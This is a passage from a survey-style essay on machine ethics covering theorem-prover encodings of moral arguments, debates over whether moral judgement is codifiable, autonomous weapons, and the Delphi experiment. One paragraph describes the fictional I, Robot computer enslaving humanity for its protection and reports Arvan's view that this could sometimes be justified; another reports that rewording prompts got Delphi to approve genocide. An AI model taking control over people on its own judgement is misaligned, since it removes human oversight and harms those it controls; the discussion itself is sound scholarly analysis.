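Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle. They entered a set of definitions and axioms and obtained a theorem rather than a verdict on a particular act. Because the argument depends on the word "I", they added David Kaplan's logic of expressions whose reference changes with the speaker. In that logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it, as "I am here now" is. This let them confirm Gewirth's claim that the last step, from "I" to every agent, is purely logical.

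Isabelle checked that the conclusion follows from the axioms, which takes less than a second on an ordinary laptop. Its model finder also showed that the axioms are consistent by constructing a model that satisfies them all, with one individual and two possible worlds. That is enough to prove consistency, but a model with only one individual doesn't test how the theory handles rights between people.

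To make the argument valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to state premises that Gewirth had left implicit and amend another:

- If something is possible, it ought to come about on condition that an agent necessarily regards it as good.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs cannot come about.
- If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. (This strengthens Kant's "ought implies can".)

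The premise about goodness supplies most of the moral content. A sceptic may agree that I have to value my freedom but deny that this gives anyone else a duty. The formal proof makes this step look easier than it is, because its symbol for obligation applies to states of affairs and does not indicate whose obligation it is. In the comments on the proof, one line is about my obligation to pursue my own freedom and the next is about an obligation on other people, but the formulas do not mark the change.

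The premise about interference is also doubtful. It implies that if a flood makes it impossible for me to be well, somebody has interfered with my well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do not claim to defend Gewirth's theory. But András Kornai has proposed using the principle to constrain an artificial general intelligence, which would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. This would not constrain a machine that could consistently reject the premise about goodness.

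### Double effect and the trolley

The doctrine of double effect concerns acts that have both good and bad effects. Roughly, it permits harm as a side effect of doing enough good, but not as a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, encoded it in a logic they call the deontic cognitive event calculus. This logic describes how events change the world over time, and has operators for what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do. An act complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

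- F1: The background information does not imply that the act is forbidden.
- F2: The net utility of its effects, added up over time to some horizon *H*, exceeds a positive threshold γ.
- F3a: The agent intends at least one good effect.
- F3b: The background information does not imply that the agent intends any bad effect.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

The formalisation leaves out a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because it requires a kind of counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute.

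In the first case, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot move in time. The agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. The input includes the layout of the tracks, everyone's position, an obligation to save the two people, a utility of −1 for each dead person at any moment, and a threshold of 0.5.

No premise forbids the agent from using the switch, so F1 holds. One death instead of two is an improvement of 1 at each later moment, which is above the threshold, so F2 holds. By a rule of the calculus, the agent intends to fulfil any obligation it knows about. It therefore intends to save the two people, and nothing implies that it intends to kill the third, so both parts of F3 hold.

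To check F4, the program deletes every formula that mentions the third person and computes what would happen without him. The trolley still turns onto the side track and the two people survive, so his death is a side effect. The program outputs that the agent may use the switch.

In their second case there is no switch, but the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which would stop the trolley but kill him. The first three conditions give the same results as before. When the program deletes the third person, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die. His death therefore counts as a means, and pushing him violates the doctrine. These verdicts are consistent with experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues, in which people's choices in trolley cases followed the doctrine regardless of their background.

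Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition of a means is far from perfect. One problem is that it removes everything about the person, not just his death. Suppose the third man pulls the lever himself, and the trolley then kills him on the side track. His death does nothing to save the other two. But when the program deletes every formula about him, nobody pulls the lever and the other two die, so the program wrongly counts his death as a means of saving them.

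The program also needs information about what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other complies with the doctrine. They say nobody can verify that a system complies if its internal workings are hidden. One could ask the system to report its intentions, but would then have to rely on its honesty.

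The same research group has formalised part of virtue ethics, which evaluates people's character as well as their acts. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) follow Linda Zagzebski's view that people learn virtue from those they admire. Roughly, an agent admires another's action if it is pleased and believes that the action did more good than harm. Someone whom the agent admires often enough becomes an exemplar. The agent then looks for kinds of action that the exemplar repeats across similar situations, and copies these traits. In a small simulation, a learner watches an admired seller report truthfully that one item is new and another is old. When asked about a third item, the learner also answers truthfully. But its honesty is conditional, because the trait it has learned is to state what it believes when doing so has positive utility.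 The definition of admiration also depends on a utility function, and Govindarajulu and colleagues leave open where this function comes from.

### A principle learned from four cases

Anderson, Anderson and Armen worked in the opposite direction with MedEthEx, a prototype adviser for health workers. It deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a patient has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2 to +2 for how far it satisfies or violates the duties to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. The program received four cases and the answers ethicists agreed on.

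It then used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a general rule to fit a set of examples. The program learned the principle that the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or seriously violate the duty to do good. The scoring system allows 18 such cases, and the principle gave the ethicists' answer in all 14 that the program had not seen.

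That is a good result from four examples, and no one had to state the principle in advance. But people chose the duties, the scale and the correct answers, and someone still has to do most of the moral thinking when scoring each new patient. Suppose Mrs Adams has stopped taking her warfarin because a neighbour told her, wrongly, that it causes dementia. Her decision is not fully autonomous and it puts her at risk of a stroke, so the nurse should try again. If she has instead read the leaflet and decided that she would rather risk a stroke than a serious bleed, her decision is fully autonomous and the nurse should accept it. In practice, both the neighbour and the leaflet might have influenced her, and the nurse would have to judge how autonomous her decision is before applying the principle.

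### Choosing the description

The Kantian programs have the same problem with describing the act. The false promise maxim can be narrowed to "When I am short of cash *and my name is John Doe*, I will falsely promise to repay a loan." Singh discusses a similar maxim as an example of tailoring, which means adjusting a maxim until it passes the test. If everyone willed this one, only people called John Doe would make false promises, and lenders would hardly notice. Line 3 of the proof would then no longer apply and the prohibition would no longer follow, even though John Doe would be doing exactly what Karli was considering.

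Banning all extra circumstances would exclude some that matter. Kim and colleagues consider an ambulance that uses its siren whenever this would get it to its destination sooner. The plan fails their test because if every ambulance did this on every trip, other drivers would start ignoring sirens. It passes if it is restricted to emergencies. Allowing sirens only in emergencies works in the same way as allowing only people called John Doe to lie, since both restrictions keep the conduct rare enough to remain effective. Only the emergency is a good reason for the conduct, but the test cannot detect this difference because it takes the agent's reasons as given.

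Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring. A maxim then contains only an act and a purpose, and a mechanical procedure turns it into a universal law by replacing names with variables. Karli's maxim becomes:

∀a₁(Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

This means that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. The procedure replaces the names "Karli" and "Jan" but keeps the predicate "has travel money". If Karli's purpose were "has money for a balloon trip over Cappadocia", written as a single predicate, the law would apply only to people who wanted that trip, and their lies would do little damage to general trust. So the law can still be tailored through the description of the purpose.

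Kim and colleagues have a better reply, which requires an action plan to state the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the act. If John Doe would tell the same lie under any other name, his name is not one of his reasons and he must leave it out. The correct description is therefore a fact about the agent, and he cannot choose whichever one he likes. This requirement deals with people who add irrelevant details in bad faith. But a man who sincerely believed that his family name put him above ordinary rules would have to include it, and his maxim might pass.

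People sometimes disagree in good faith about how to describe an action. Singh mentions a dispute about a man who plans to marry and share his life with another man. Critics of Kant take the man's maxim to be that, as a man, he will marry a man. They argue that this fails Kant's test because people would stop having children if all men married men. Kantians often reply that the correct maxim is to marry a man if he loves him, which everyone could adopt. The same marriage is therefore prohibited under the first maxim but permissible under the second. Singh says that choosing the correct maxim requires understanding that people generally marry for love, and not solely because of their partner's gender. This knowledge about society has to come from outside the proof.

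### What a machine-checked proof adds

Philosophers call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true, which is different from the soundness of a logic explained earlier. A proof assistant can establish that an argument is valid. But most disputes in ethics are about premises, and someone who disagrees with the conclusion of a machine-checked proof can reject one of its premises.

Defenders reply that it is useful to know exactly what the premises are. Gewirth's argument has been controversial for decades, and a critic can see from Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's version which assumptions she must deny. Singh found that the Formula of Universal Law would be inconsistent if it applied to maxims whose circumstances already contained the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Philosophers had apparently not discussed excluding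 such maxims before. Because Isabelle can list the facts that each proof uses, anyone can also see that the proof about the murderer does not depend on Korsgaard's premises.

A proof assistant can show that a moral argument needs another premise. This mainly helps people who are trying to describe moral reasoning accurately. It is less help to someone who wants a program to make good decisions, because the proof assistant will also derive conclusions from a premise that is consistent but false.

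In 2022 Singh considered translating real situations into maxims an open problem. In one of Singh's examples, a drone might bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Someone has to decide whether the hospital belongs in the maxim before a theorem prover can do anything. Language models have since made it much easier to turn ordinary text into formulas, and researchers now pair them with logical software that does the inference. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) addresses logical reasoning in general by sampling repeatedly from a language model and calling a solver. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) applies a language model and theorem proving to explanations written in everyday language.

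Such a combination could turn a paragraph about the drone into a maxim and pass it to a system like Singh's. A solver can catch syntax errors and contradictory premises. But both marriage maxims would pass those checks, as would versions of the drone's maxim with and without the hospital. The language model would make the choice that Singh left to people, and *Draft-and-Prune* acknowledges that its method inherits the limitations and biases of the models it uses.

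## Can moral judgement be captured in rules at all?

The programs in the previous section could run only after somebody had described the case, which took moral judgement. One could try to write rules for that step too, and then rules for applying those rules, but a tradition going back to Aristotle holds that nobody could finish writing them. On this view, moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that no finite set of principles captures it in a form that can be applied without further moral judgement.

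*Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (Seo and Thorson, 2022) borrows an example from the playwright Jean Kerr. Expecting guests for dinner, Kerr told her three sons to stay out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and keep their bicycles off the front steps. She didn't tell them not to eat the daisies on the table, and they left only three stems. A longer list of rules could have prevented this only if she had foreseen that they might eat the flowers.

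### What a kind person knows

The best-known modern argument against codifiability is in McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He starts with a kind person, who reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it because she sees that it does. McDowell compares this sensitivity to perception and counts it as knowledge because it gets things right.

It is natural to ask what exactly she knows. If she knew a set of universal principles, her verdicts would follow from them and the facts, just as "a nurse ought to telephone Mrs Adams" followed from the fever rule and her temperature. McDowell denies that anyone could write those principles down. His argument runs roughly as follows:

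1. If her outlook were codifiable, applying the code mechanically to the facts would always give her verdict.
2. However carefully she drew up a code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong.
3. She need not have changed her mind in these cases. The code never fully expressed what she thought.
4. So her outlook is not codifiable.

Kindness shows why moral judgement would be hard to write as code. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes a person's rights matter more. A nurse who refuses to show a patient's medical notes to his daughter may upset her, but the patient has a right to keep them private. Someone who always gave in to other people's feelings would often act wrongly, so McDowell thinks real kindness includes a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. If so, a programmer could not write a kindness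 module first and add fairness later.

McDowell says that nobody can rank concerns in advance for every predicament life may bring. Suppose a woman misses a party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for her friend explains what she did, but other concerns might also have moved her, and on another day one of them should. Her idea of how to live shows in which fact strikes her as the important one. McDowell's view challenges the logics of obligation described earlier, which need somebody to supply a ranking of worlds or a priority among defaults. If he is right, a person can do that only one case at a time.

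McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. When courage requires a soldier to stay, he says, the danger is "silenced" and gives the soldier no reason to leave, not even one that is outweighed. A program that simply added up scores would misrepresent this. But a programmer could easily let one consideration reduce another's score to zero, so silencing alone does not prevent moral judgement from being expressed in a formal language.

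The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which McDowell supports with little more than the claim that it should seem right "to an unprejudiced eye". Experience supports him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that exceptions to moral principles are common and that exceptions to the exceptions are not unusual. Still, the codes people have written so far are short enough to read, and their failure is weak evidence about codes a million times longer.

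McDowell thinks people resist his conclusion because of a prejudice about rationality. They assume that a person who judges consistently must be following a principle that someone could formulate. He spends much of the paper arguing against this assumption, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

### How to go on after 1000

A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he replies that he is going on in the same way as before. Two rules fit everything he wrote up to 1000:

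- Add 2 to every number.
- Add 2 to numbers below 1000, and 4 to all other numbers.

More examples would not settle the matter, because infinitely many rules fit any finite series. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 are the first four values of both 2*n* and 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4), but the fifth value is 10 under the first rule and 34 under the second. Asking the pupil for his rule would not help either, because he might say "I'm adding 2 each time" and understand those words differently from us.

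McDowell thinks we are entitled to expect the pupil to write 1002. He follows the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who held that our confidence rests on a shared form of life, in which people have similar interests and feelings and the same things strike them as alike. The expectation is no safer if we assume, as people tend to, that understanding "add 2" puts a mechanism in the mind that will produce the right numbers for ever, because the only evidence for the mechanism is the same finite stretch of behaviour. McDowell admits that the thought that our confidence rests on a shared form of life can bring on a kind of vertigo, and he thinks the picture of rules as rails that keep us on course is a myth people invented to calm themselves.

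McDowell argues that moral judgement can legitimately depend on a shared way of seeing things, since even a proof depends on people agreeing at each step about what counts as doing the same thing. In a moral disagreement, someone who thinks a remark was cruel may run out of arguments and be left saying "Don't you see?" According to the prejudice, either she could in principle state a formula for cruelty that would prove her right, or there is nothing to see and she is merely deciding what to call cruel, but McDowell rejects both options.

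This is a good defence of someone who judges without a code, but it does not show that no code is possible. Wittgenstein's puzzle about the number series applies to addition, and a pocket calculator can add. So whatever the puzzle proves about rules, it does not by itself prove that a machine cannot do what people do when they follow one.

Seo and Thorson assume that human moral reasoning is a kind of computation, and they treat an ethical rule as a procedure with blanks to fill in. The rule "When shopping, do not remove items without paying" has no effect until something recognises that the place is a shop, which takes further rules, most of which people use unknowingly.

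They also think the teacher could not end the argument by writing "add 2" as a computer program and telling the pupil that this is what she means. To read the program, the pupil has to follow the rules of the programming language, and he could misunderstand those too. Running the program would not settle the question either, because computers have faults and programs have errors, and nobody can call an output an error without some idea of what it should have been.

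Seo and Thorson mainly distinguish rule-governed behaviour from rule-following behaviour. A falling rock is rule-governed, because physical laws describe what it does. A diner who works out a tip is following a rule, and she can get it wrong. Other people can then correct her, and Seo and Thorson hold that without such a community, following a rule would be no different from believing that one is following it. Ethical rules also change as people argue about them. A language model that has learned from a fixed collection of text does not take part in those arguments, so Seo and Thorson classify it as only rule-governed and expect its ethics to become outdated. They do not rule out a machine that does take part, but they worry that such machines would be fast and easy to copy, and might come to dominate the discussion.

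Most of this concerns whether a machine has moral competence. A model that reproduced a community's current verdicts would perform well today, whether or not it followed rules in Seo and Thorson's sense, and its makers could retrain it when opinions changed. A harder problem, which they acknowledge, is that there may be no agreed community to consult. Almost everyone will tell the pupil that 1004 is a mistake, but people disagree about abortion and capital punishment, so a programmer who appeals to shared practice must still decide whose practice to encode.

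### Reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the leading defender of moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general moral principles. He argues for it mainly from holism about reasons, according to which a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with the example of a funny remark. The fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it at a dinner among friends, but may be a reason to keep quiet at a funeral, where laughter would hurt the widow. Similarly, the pleasure an act gives somebody usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse.

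A change of verdict supports holism only if a feature's own contribution changes, as in the torturer's case. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She decides it was right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again when she finds out that many more people died as a result. The broken promise may have counted against the act throughout, with the rescue outweighing it and the deaths later adding to the case against the act.

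If holism is true, nobody can give each feature a fixed value and add up the total, as Bentham proposed to do with pleasures and pains. But holism does not rule out moral principles. When a landing light has a switch at each end of the stairs, whether putting one switch up turns the light on or off depends on the position of the other. Yet the rule that the light is on when exactly one switch is up covers every case. A moral principle could work in the same way. "Funniness counts in favour of a remark unless the remark would hurt someone, and then it counts against" is a general principle in which the same feature can count for or against a remark.

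To get from holism to particularism, Dancy must also claim that no finite list covers all the ways context can alter a reason, because holism alone does not imply this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, holism is only the claim that any reason could behave differently in some possible case, which is compatible with some reasons never actually doing so.

Defenders of principles can also allow them to have exceptions. "Keep your promises, other things being equal" can still be true if one should sometimes break a promise to save a life, and default logic provides a way to draw exact conclusions from such principles. Pointing out exceptions is then a much weaker objection. But a program still has to identify the cases in which other things are not equal, and if the list of those cases is endless, writing them as defaults will not make it finite.

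People who are not writing a program may not need a complete list of moral rules. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. For example, "buy low and sell high" is a standard that explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is a guide and more useful as advice. A guide can be valuable even if applying it takes judgement, so someone who thinks morality cannot be reduced to rules can still teach children to keep promises.

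### An argument about autonomous weapons

In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser turned uncodifiability into an objection to weapons that choose their own targets. John Danaher, a legal scholar, sets out the core of it on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. With its background assumption about war included, the argument is:

1. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war should be able to exercise moral judgement.
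2. An autonomous weapon could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement were codifiable, because programmers control a machine by giving it explicit instructions.
3. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.
5. So there is a strong moral reason not to let autonomous weapons make these decisions.

Purves and his colleagues wanted an objection that better engineering could not overcome. Objections about poor sensors will no longer apply once sensors improve, but premises 2 and 3, if true, hold for every future machine. For premise 3, they rely on McDowell, Dancy and others, and add that many philosophers who do believe in moral principles think applying them takes moral judgement. For premise 2, they cite the long-standing AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind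 human decisions.

Danaher thinks that both premises rest on deeply uncertain metaphysical assumptions, and he has more specific objections to premise 2. Programmers do give machines explicit instructions, but these may be instructions for learning from a large set of examples, in which case nobody has to write down the principles of moral judgement. Someone might also copy the workings of a human brain in a computer without knowing what principles, if any, the brain applies. Brain emulation remains speculative, but learning from examples is now the normal way to build such systems.

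He also reports an objection to the final step. A soldier with sound moral judgement might choose the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and gets facts wrong, while a machine without moral judgement might do so 5% of the time. These figures are invented, but it is hard to believe that one should always prefer the soldier. Purves and his colleagues answer with a second argument, about acting for the right reasons, which concerns what a machine possesses and does not depend on whether moral judgement can be codified.

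### Arvan's trilemma

Even a machine with the right principles would have to interpret the words in them. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that existing ways of building moral machines leave only three options, all bad.

A designer can define moral terms strictly. Kant said we should never treat people merely as means, and a cautious programmer might define this as never using physical force against anyone who is not already harming somebody. A robot following this definition could not drag a man off a collapsing bridge. The programmer could add an exception for rescues, but people do not agree on a full list of exceptions. Simpler principles such as "Don't kill innocent people" have the same problem, because the meanings of "kill", "innocent" and "people" are all disputed.

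Alternatively, the designer can let the machine choose between interpretations. Arvan's example is the film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer must not injure human beings or allow them to come to harm. It reasons that people constantly harm each other through war and crime, and sets out to enslave them for their own protection. Arvan does not want to forbid that interpretation in all circumstances, because he thinks temporarily enslaving humanity could be justified if nothing else would prevent a nuclear war that killed everyone.

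The remaining option is to let the machine learn what moral words mean from human behaviour. Arvan objects that it would learn from people's cruelty as well as their kindness, and that its designers could not predict the result.

Arvan tests the trilemma on GenEth, a successor to the MedEthEx program by two of the same researchers. GenEth learned a principle about when a car should take over from its driver, and it agreed with 88% of five ethicists' answers to 24 multiple-choice questions. Arvan objects that the percentage doesn't reflect how bad the wrong answers are, and that the questions, including one about a bale of hay in the road, were easy.

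The principle itself has a more basic fault. As Arvan prints it, one act is preferable to another if it does better on any one of three tests: staying in lane, preventing a collision, or preventing imminent harm. Suppose a child runs in front of the car. Staying in lane is preferable to swerving by the first test, and swerving is preferable to staying in lane by the other two. A person sees at once that the child matters more than the lane, but the principle doesn't rank the three tests by importance.

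The first two options do not prove that moral machines are impossible. Legislators face the same choice. If they define every term in a statute rigidly, it will give absurd results in some cases, and if they leave terms open, clever people will find loopholes. They usually compromise and let courts deal with the rest. Much of Arvan's evidence is also disagreement about what moral terms mean, which shows that there is no agreed code, though there could still be a correct one.

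Arvan believes that people settle what their principles mean by imagining possible pasts and futures and negotiating with one another. He thinks a machine with similar abilities and motives might eventually do this more reliably than people do. Its designers would give it the motive to find out which interpretations the moral community accepts and to keep broadly within them, rather than programming the meanings in or leaving the machine to develop its own.

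### Learning from a few cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a general argument that there must be something for a code to capture. It starts from the way people learn moral words:

1. People learn words such as "cruel" from a finite number of examples.
2. They then apply these words to new cases, and largely agree with one another.
3. They could not do this unless the old and new cases had something in common that a learner could detect.
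4. So a pattern connects the cases, and it lies in their ordinary, non-moral features.

The last step relies on supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one remark was cruel and another was not, they must also differ in something else, perhaps in what was said, to whom or with what intention. Particularists who reject the conclusion say that the moral is shapeless, meaning that cruel acts, for example, share no pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. Tsu defends this position in *Shapelessness and predication* and finds no compelling argument against it in Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

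Supervenience implies that some true generalisation links complete non-moral descriptions to moral verdicts. But this generalisation could be an enormous list of every possible situation, with a mass of irrelevant detail in each entry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides generally agree that such a list would not count as a set of moral principles, because it would not explain anything.

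McDowell considered how people learn from examples two decades before Jackson, Pettit and Smith. He too found it remarkable that a child can see a few cases, hear some talk about them, and then cope with new ones. But he thought it would be no less remarkable if the child had extracted a universal formula from those cases, since the child would have to guess a formula that no adult can state. He preferred to say that, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, a few examples are enough to change which situations strike a learner as similar.

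This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that children learn a formula, but it works less well against the claim that there is a pattern. People recognise a friend's face from a new angle without being able to say how, but presumably something in the face makes this possible. If common human nature leads people to group the same acts together, then those acts at least share the property of being grouped together by creatures with such brains and such an upbringing. A full account of that pattern might be far too long to read, and it would not tell a puzzled person why cruelty is wrong, but a program could still track the pattern.

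### Tacit rules and the trolley

John Mikhail, an American legal scholar, argues that ordinary people already follow computable moral rules without knowing it. He models this "moral grammar" on Noam Chomsky's theory of language, in which speakers follow grammatical rules that most of them cannot state.

On Mikhail's account, someone who hears about a trolley case first works out what happens in what order and what causes what. She then identifies the good and bad effects, and infers which of them the agent aims at and which are side effects. The result is a tree-shaped diagram of the act. Finally, she applies a few rules to the tree, including prohibitions of intentional killing and battery (unwanted physical contact) and a version of the doctrine of double effect. Mikhail claims that people already have a rule of the kind that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote for a machine.

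The evidence comes from experiments by Mikhail, Marc Hauser and others. They used versions of the switch and pushing cases described earlier, with five people on the main track and the man to be pushed standing on a footbridge. Most participants approved of using the switch, but few approved of pushing the man. Many could not give a reason that distinguished the cases, as one would expect if the rules are tacit.

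Another pair of cases is a finer test of the doctrine of double effect. In both, the side track loops back towards the five people, so something on the loop has to stop the trolley. In one version a heavy man stops it, and his death is part of how the five survive. In the other a heavy object stops it, and a man who happens to be standing in front of the object dies. The switch and the number of deaths are the same. More people approved of turning the trolley in the second version, as the doctrine predicts, though the difference was much smaller than between the side track and footbridge cases.

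That gap suggests the doctrine does not explain everything. Joshua Greene and colleagues later found that people object less to using a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor in the footbridge than to pushing him by hand. In both cases his death is the means of stopping the trolley, so part of the resistance to pushing seems to come from the use of muscular force, which few people would defend as a moral principle. Mikhail could add a rule about force to his grammar, but a grammar explains less when its rules are added after each experiment to fit results it did not predict.

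The comparison with language also has limits. A construction is grammatical in a dialect if all its speakers accept it, but slavery is wrong even in a society where everybody accepts it. A moral grammar would describe the judgements people make, including their mistakes. People also change their moral opinions in response to argument, whereas argument rarely makes an ungrammatical sentence sound right. Finally, a trolley story states who is in danger and what each choice will do, so participants don't have to notice which facts matter, the part of moral judgement that McDowell thought most important.

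Even so, the experiments undermine the common inference that people who cannot state a rule are not following one. The hidden grammar is a testable hypothesis, and some of its predictions turned out to be true, even if McDowell might call it another piece of imaginary clockwork.

### Codifiable and computable

Arguments against rules often conflate whether moral judgement is codifiable with whether it is computable. It is codifiable if a finite set of principles captures it and people can apply them without further moral judgement. It is computable if some algorithm gives the right verdict for every case, given a description of the facts. Computable judgement need not be codifiable. An algorithm is also a finite set of instructions, but it may consist of billions of instructions for multiplying numbers, none of which mention promises, harm or anything else a person would recognise as a reason.

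The argument about autonomous weapons depends on using "codifiable" in two senses. Premise 2 is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable. This is plausible if any program counts as a code, because a computer has to run some program. Premise 3 is that moral judgement is not codifiable, and the evidence for it is that the principles people write down keep meeting exceptions. That evidence is about principles people can state and use, so it is little help in judging whether some long, unreadable program would give the right verdicts. If "codifiable" has the same sense in both premises, one of them lacks support.

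McDowell calls it idle to imagine a psychological mechanism behind someone's grasp of a rule, but he allows that a scientific account of a physiological mechanism could give us good grounds for predicting what she will do. He denies that the prediction would cover everything we expect of her. He imagines a person who correctly writes 1002 after 1000 but feels detached from it, as if a habit had taken over from her reason. Her answer is right, but something we expect of her is still missing. The example raises a doubt about whether a system that produces the right answers has the competence, and that doubt would remain even if moral judgement were computable.

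None of this proves that moral judgement is computable. Systems that learn from examples are only a partial test, since nobody writes out their principles. A suitable program might also exist without anyone being able to find it. Seo and Thorson discuss Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when computers warned of incoming American missiles. He had orders to pass the warning up at once, but he doubted that it could have cleared the supposed 28 or 29 levels of checks so quickly, so he reported a malfunction instead. Since Seo and Thorson assume that human reasoning is computation, they conclude that some set of rules would have reproduced his decision, but they cannot say how a programmer could have identified those rules beforehand.

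## Do systems that learn from examples avoid the problem of rules?

Machine learning is a way of finding programs that nobody knows how to write. For example, programmers can collect remarks that people have labelled cruel or harmless, without stating what makes a remark cruel. A training algorithm adjusts a very large formula until its output mostly agrees with those labels. If moral judgement is computable but not codifiable, machine learning may be the only practical way to get it from a machine.

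### Arithmetic without principles

A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the totals through a simple function to the next layer, which does the same. A network is as formal as a proof in the sense that a clerk could do all of this on paper without knowing what any of the numbers stood for.

Even a tiny network can handle a reason that changes sides, such as the funniness of a remark. Let *f* be 1 if the remark is funny and 0 if it is not, and let *h* be 1 if it would hurt someone and 0 if it would not. Two steps are enough:

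1. *u* = max(0, *f* + *h* − 1)
2. score = *f* − 2*u*

The intermediate number *u* is 1 only when the remark is both funny and hurtful. A funny, harmless remark therefore scores 1, a funny, hurtful one scores −1, and a remark that isn't funny scores 0 whether or not it is hurtful. Adding a fixed value for funniness to a fixed value for hurtfulness could not produce these scores.

Here a person chose the weights, but in a real network the training algorithm sets them. They start more or less random, and after each batch of examples the algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large network has billions of weights, and usually no single one of them represents hurtfulness.

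The objections from holism and from endless exceptions therefore don't apply to networks. A network trained on other stories about children and table decorations might even classify eating Jean Kerr's daisies correctly.

Other objections still apply to systems that learn from examples. Like the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000, a network can agree with a million examples and then get the next case wrong. Somebody still has to decide whose judgements to collect. The labels also record what people call wrong, which may differ from what is wrong.

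### The Delphi experiment

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, released Delphi, the first large test of this approach. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the system, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) described its successes and failures more fully.

The team assembled the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements from existing datasets. Most of the annotators were educated, white American crowdworkers. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. To create Delphi, the team used the Norm Bank to further train a language model with 11 billion weights, already trained on common-sense questions. When a user typed in a situation, Delphi classified it as good,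 bad or a matter of discretion and added a short phrase such as "it's rude".

On situations that were not in its training data, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-3 was 60.2%, or 82.8% with worked examples in its prompt, and for the later GPT-4 it was 79.5% without examples. The comparison favours Delphi, because its training and test questions came from the same datasets. GPT-3's improvement with examples suggests that some of its mismatches arose because the original prompt did not show what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

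Delphi could also adjust its judgements to added details. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. To test this ability, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. When a new detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's output always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also matched the size of the change. When trained on only 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 examples, it still reached 86.9% accuracy on the Norm Bank. So a model that had already processed a great deal of text needed only a moderate number of cases to learn much of the pattern in these judgements.

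People soon found that rewording a question could change Delphi's verdict. According to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database, Delphi condemned "drunk driving" but approved of "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". Adding "if it makes everyone happy" could get it to approve of genocide. *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, reported that Delphi judged actions done "without apologizing" to be rude, even walking through a door. Some of the worst answers disappeared in later versions, as Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* noted, and the website added warnings.

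The network could make these mistakes and still score 92.8% because the test questions resembled the training questions, and few crowdworkers had judged cases like genocide that makes everyone happy. In ordinary situations, "if it makes everyone happy" probably is a sign that an act is harmless. Someone who understood why would see that it does not excuse genocide, but a network can score well without learning this limit.

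Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the researchers inserted the word "should", the figure fell to 0.2%. They count every disagreement as bias, but the original sentences may be read as reports of the rights people have in practice, and such reports are sometimes false.

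### Surveying opinion and judging

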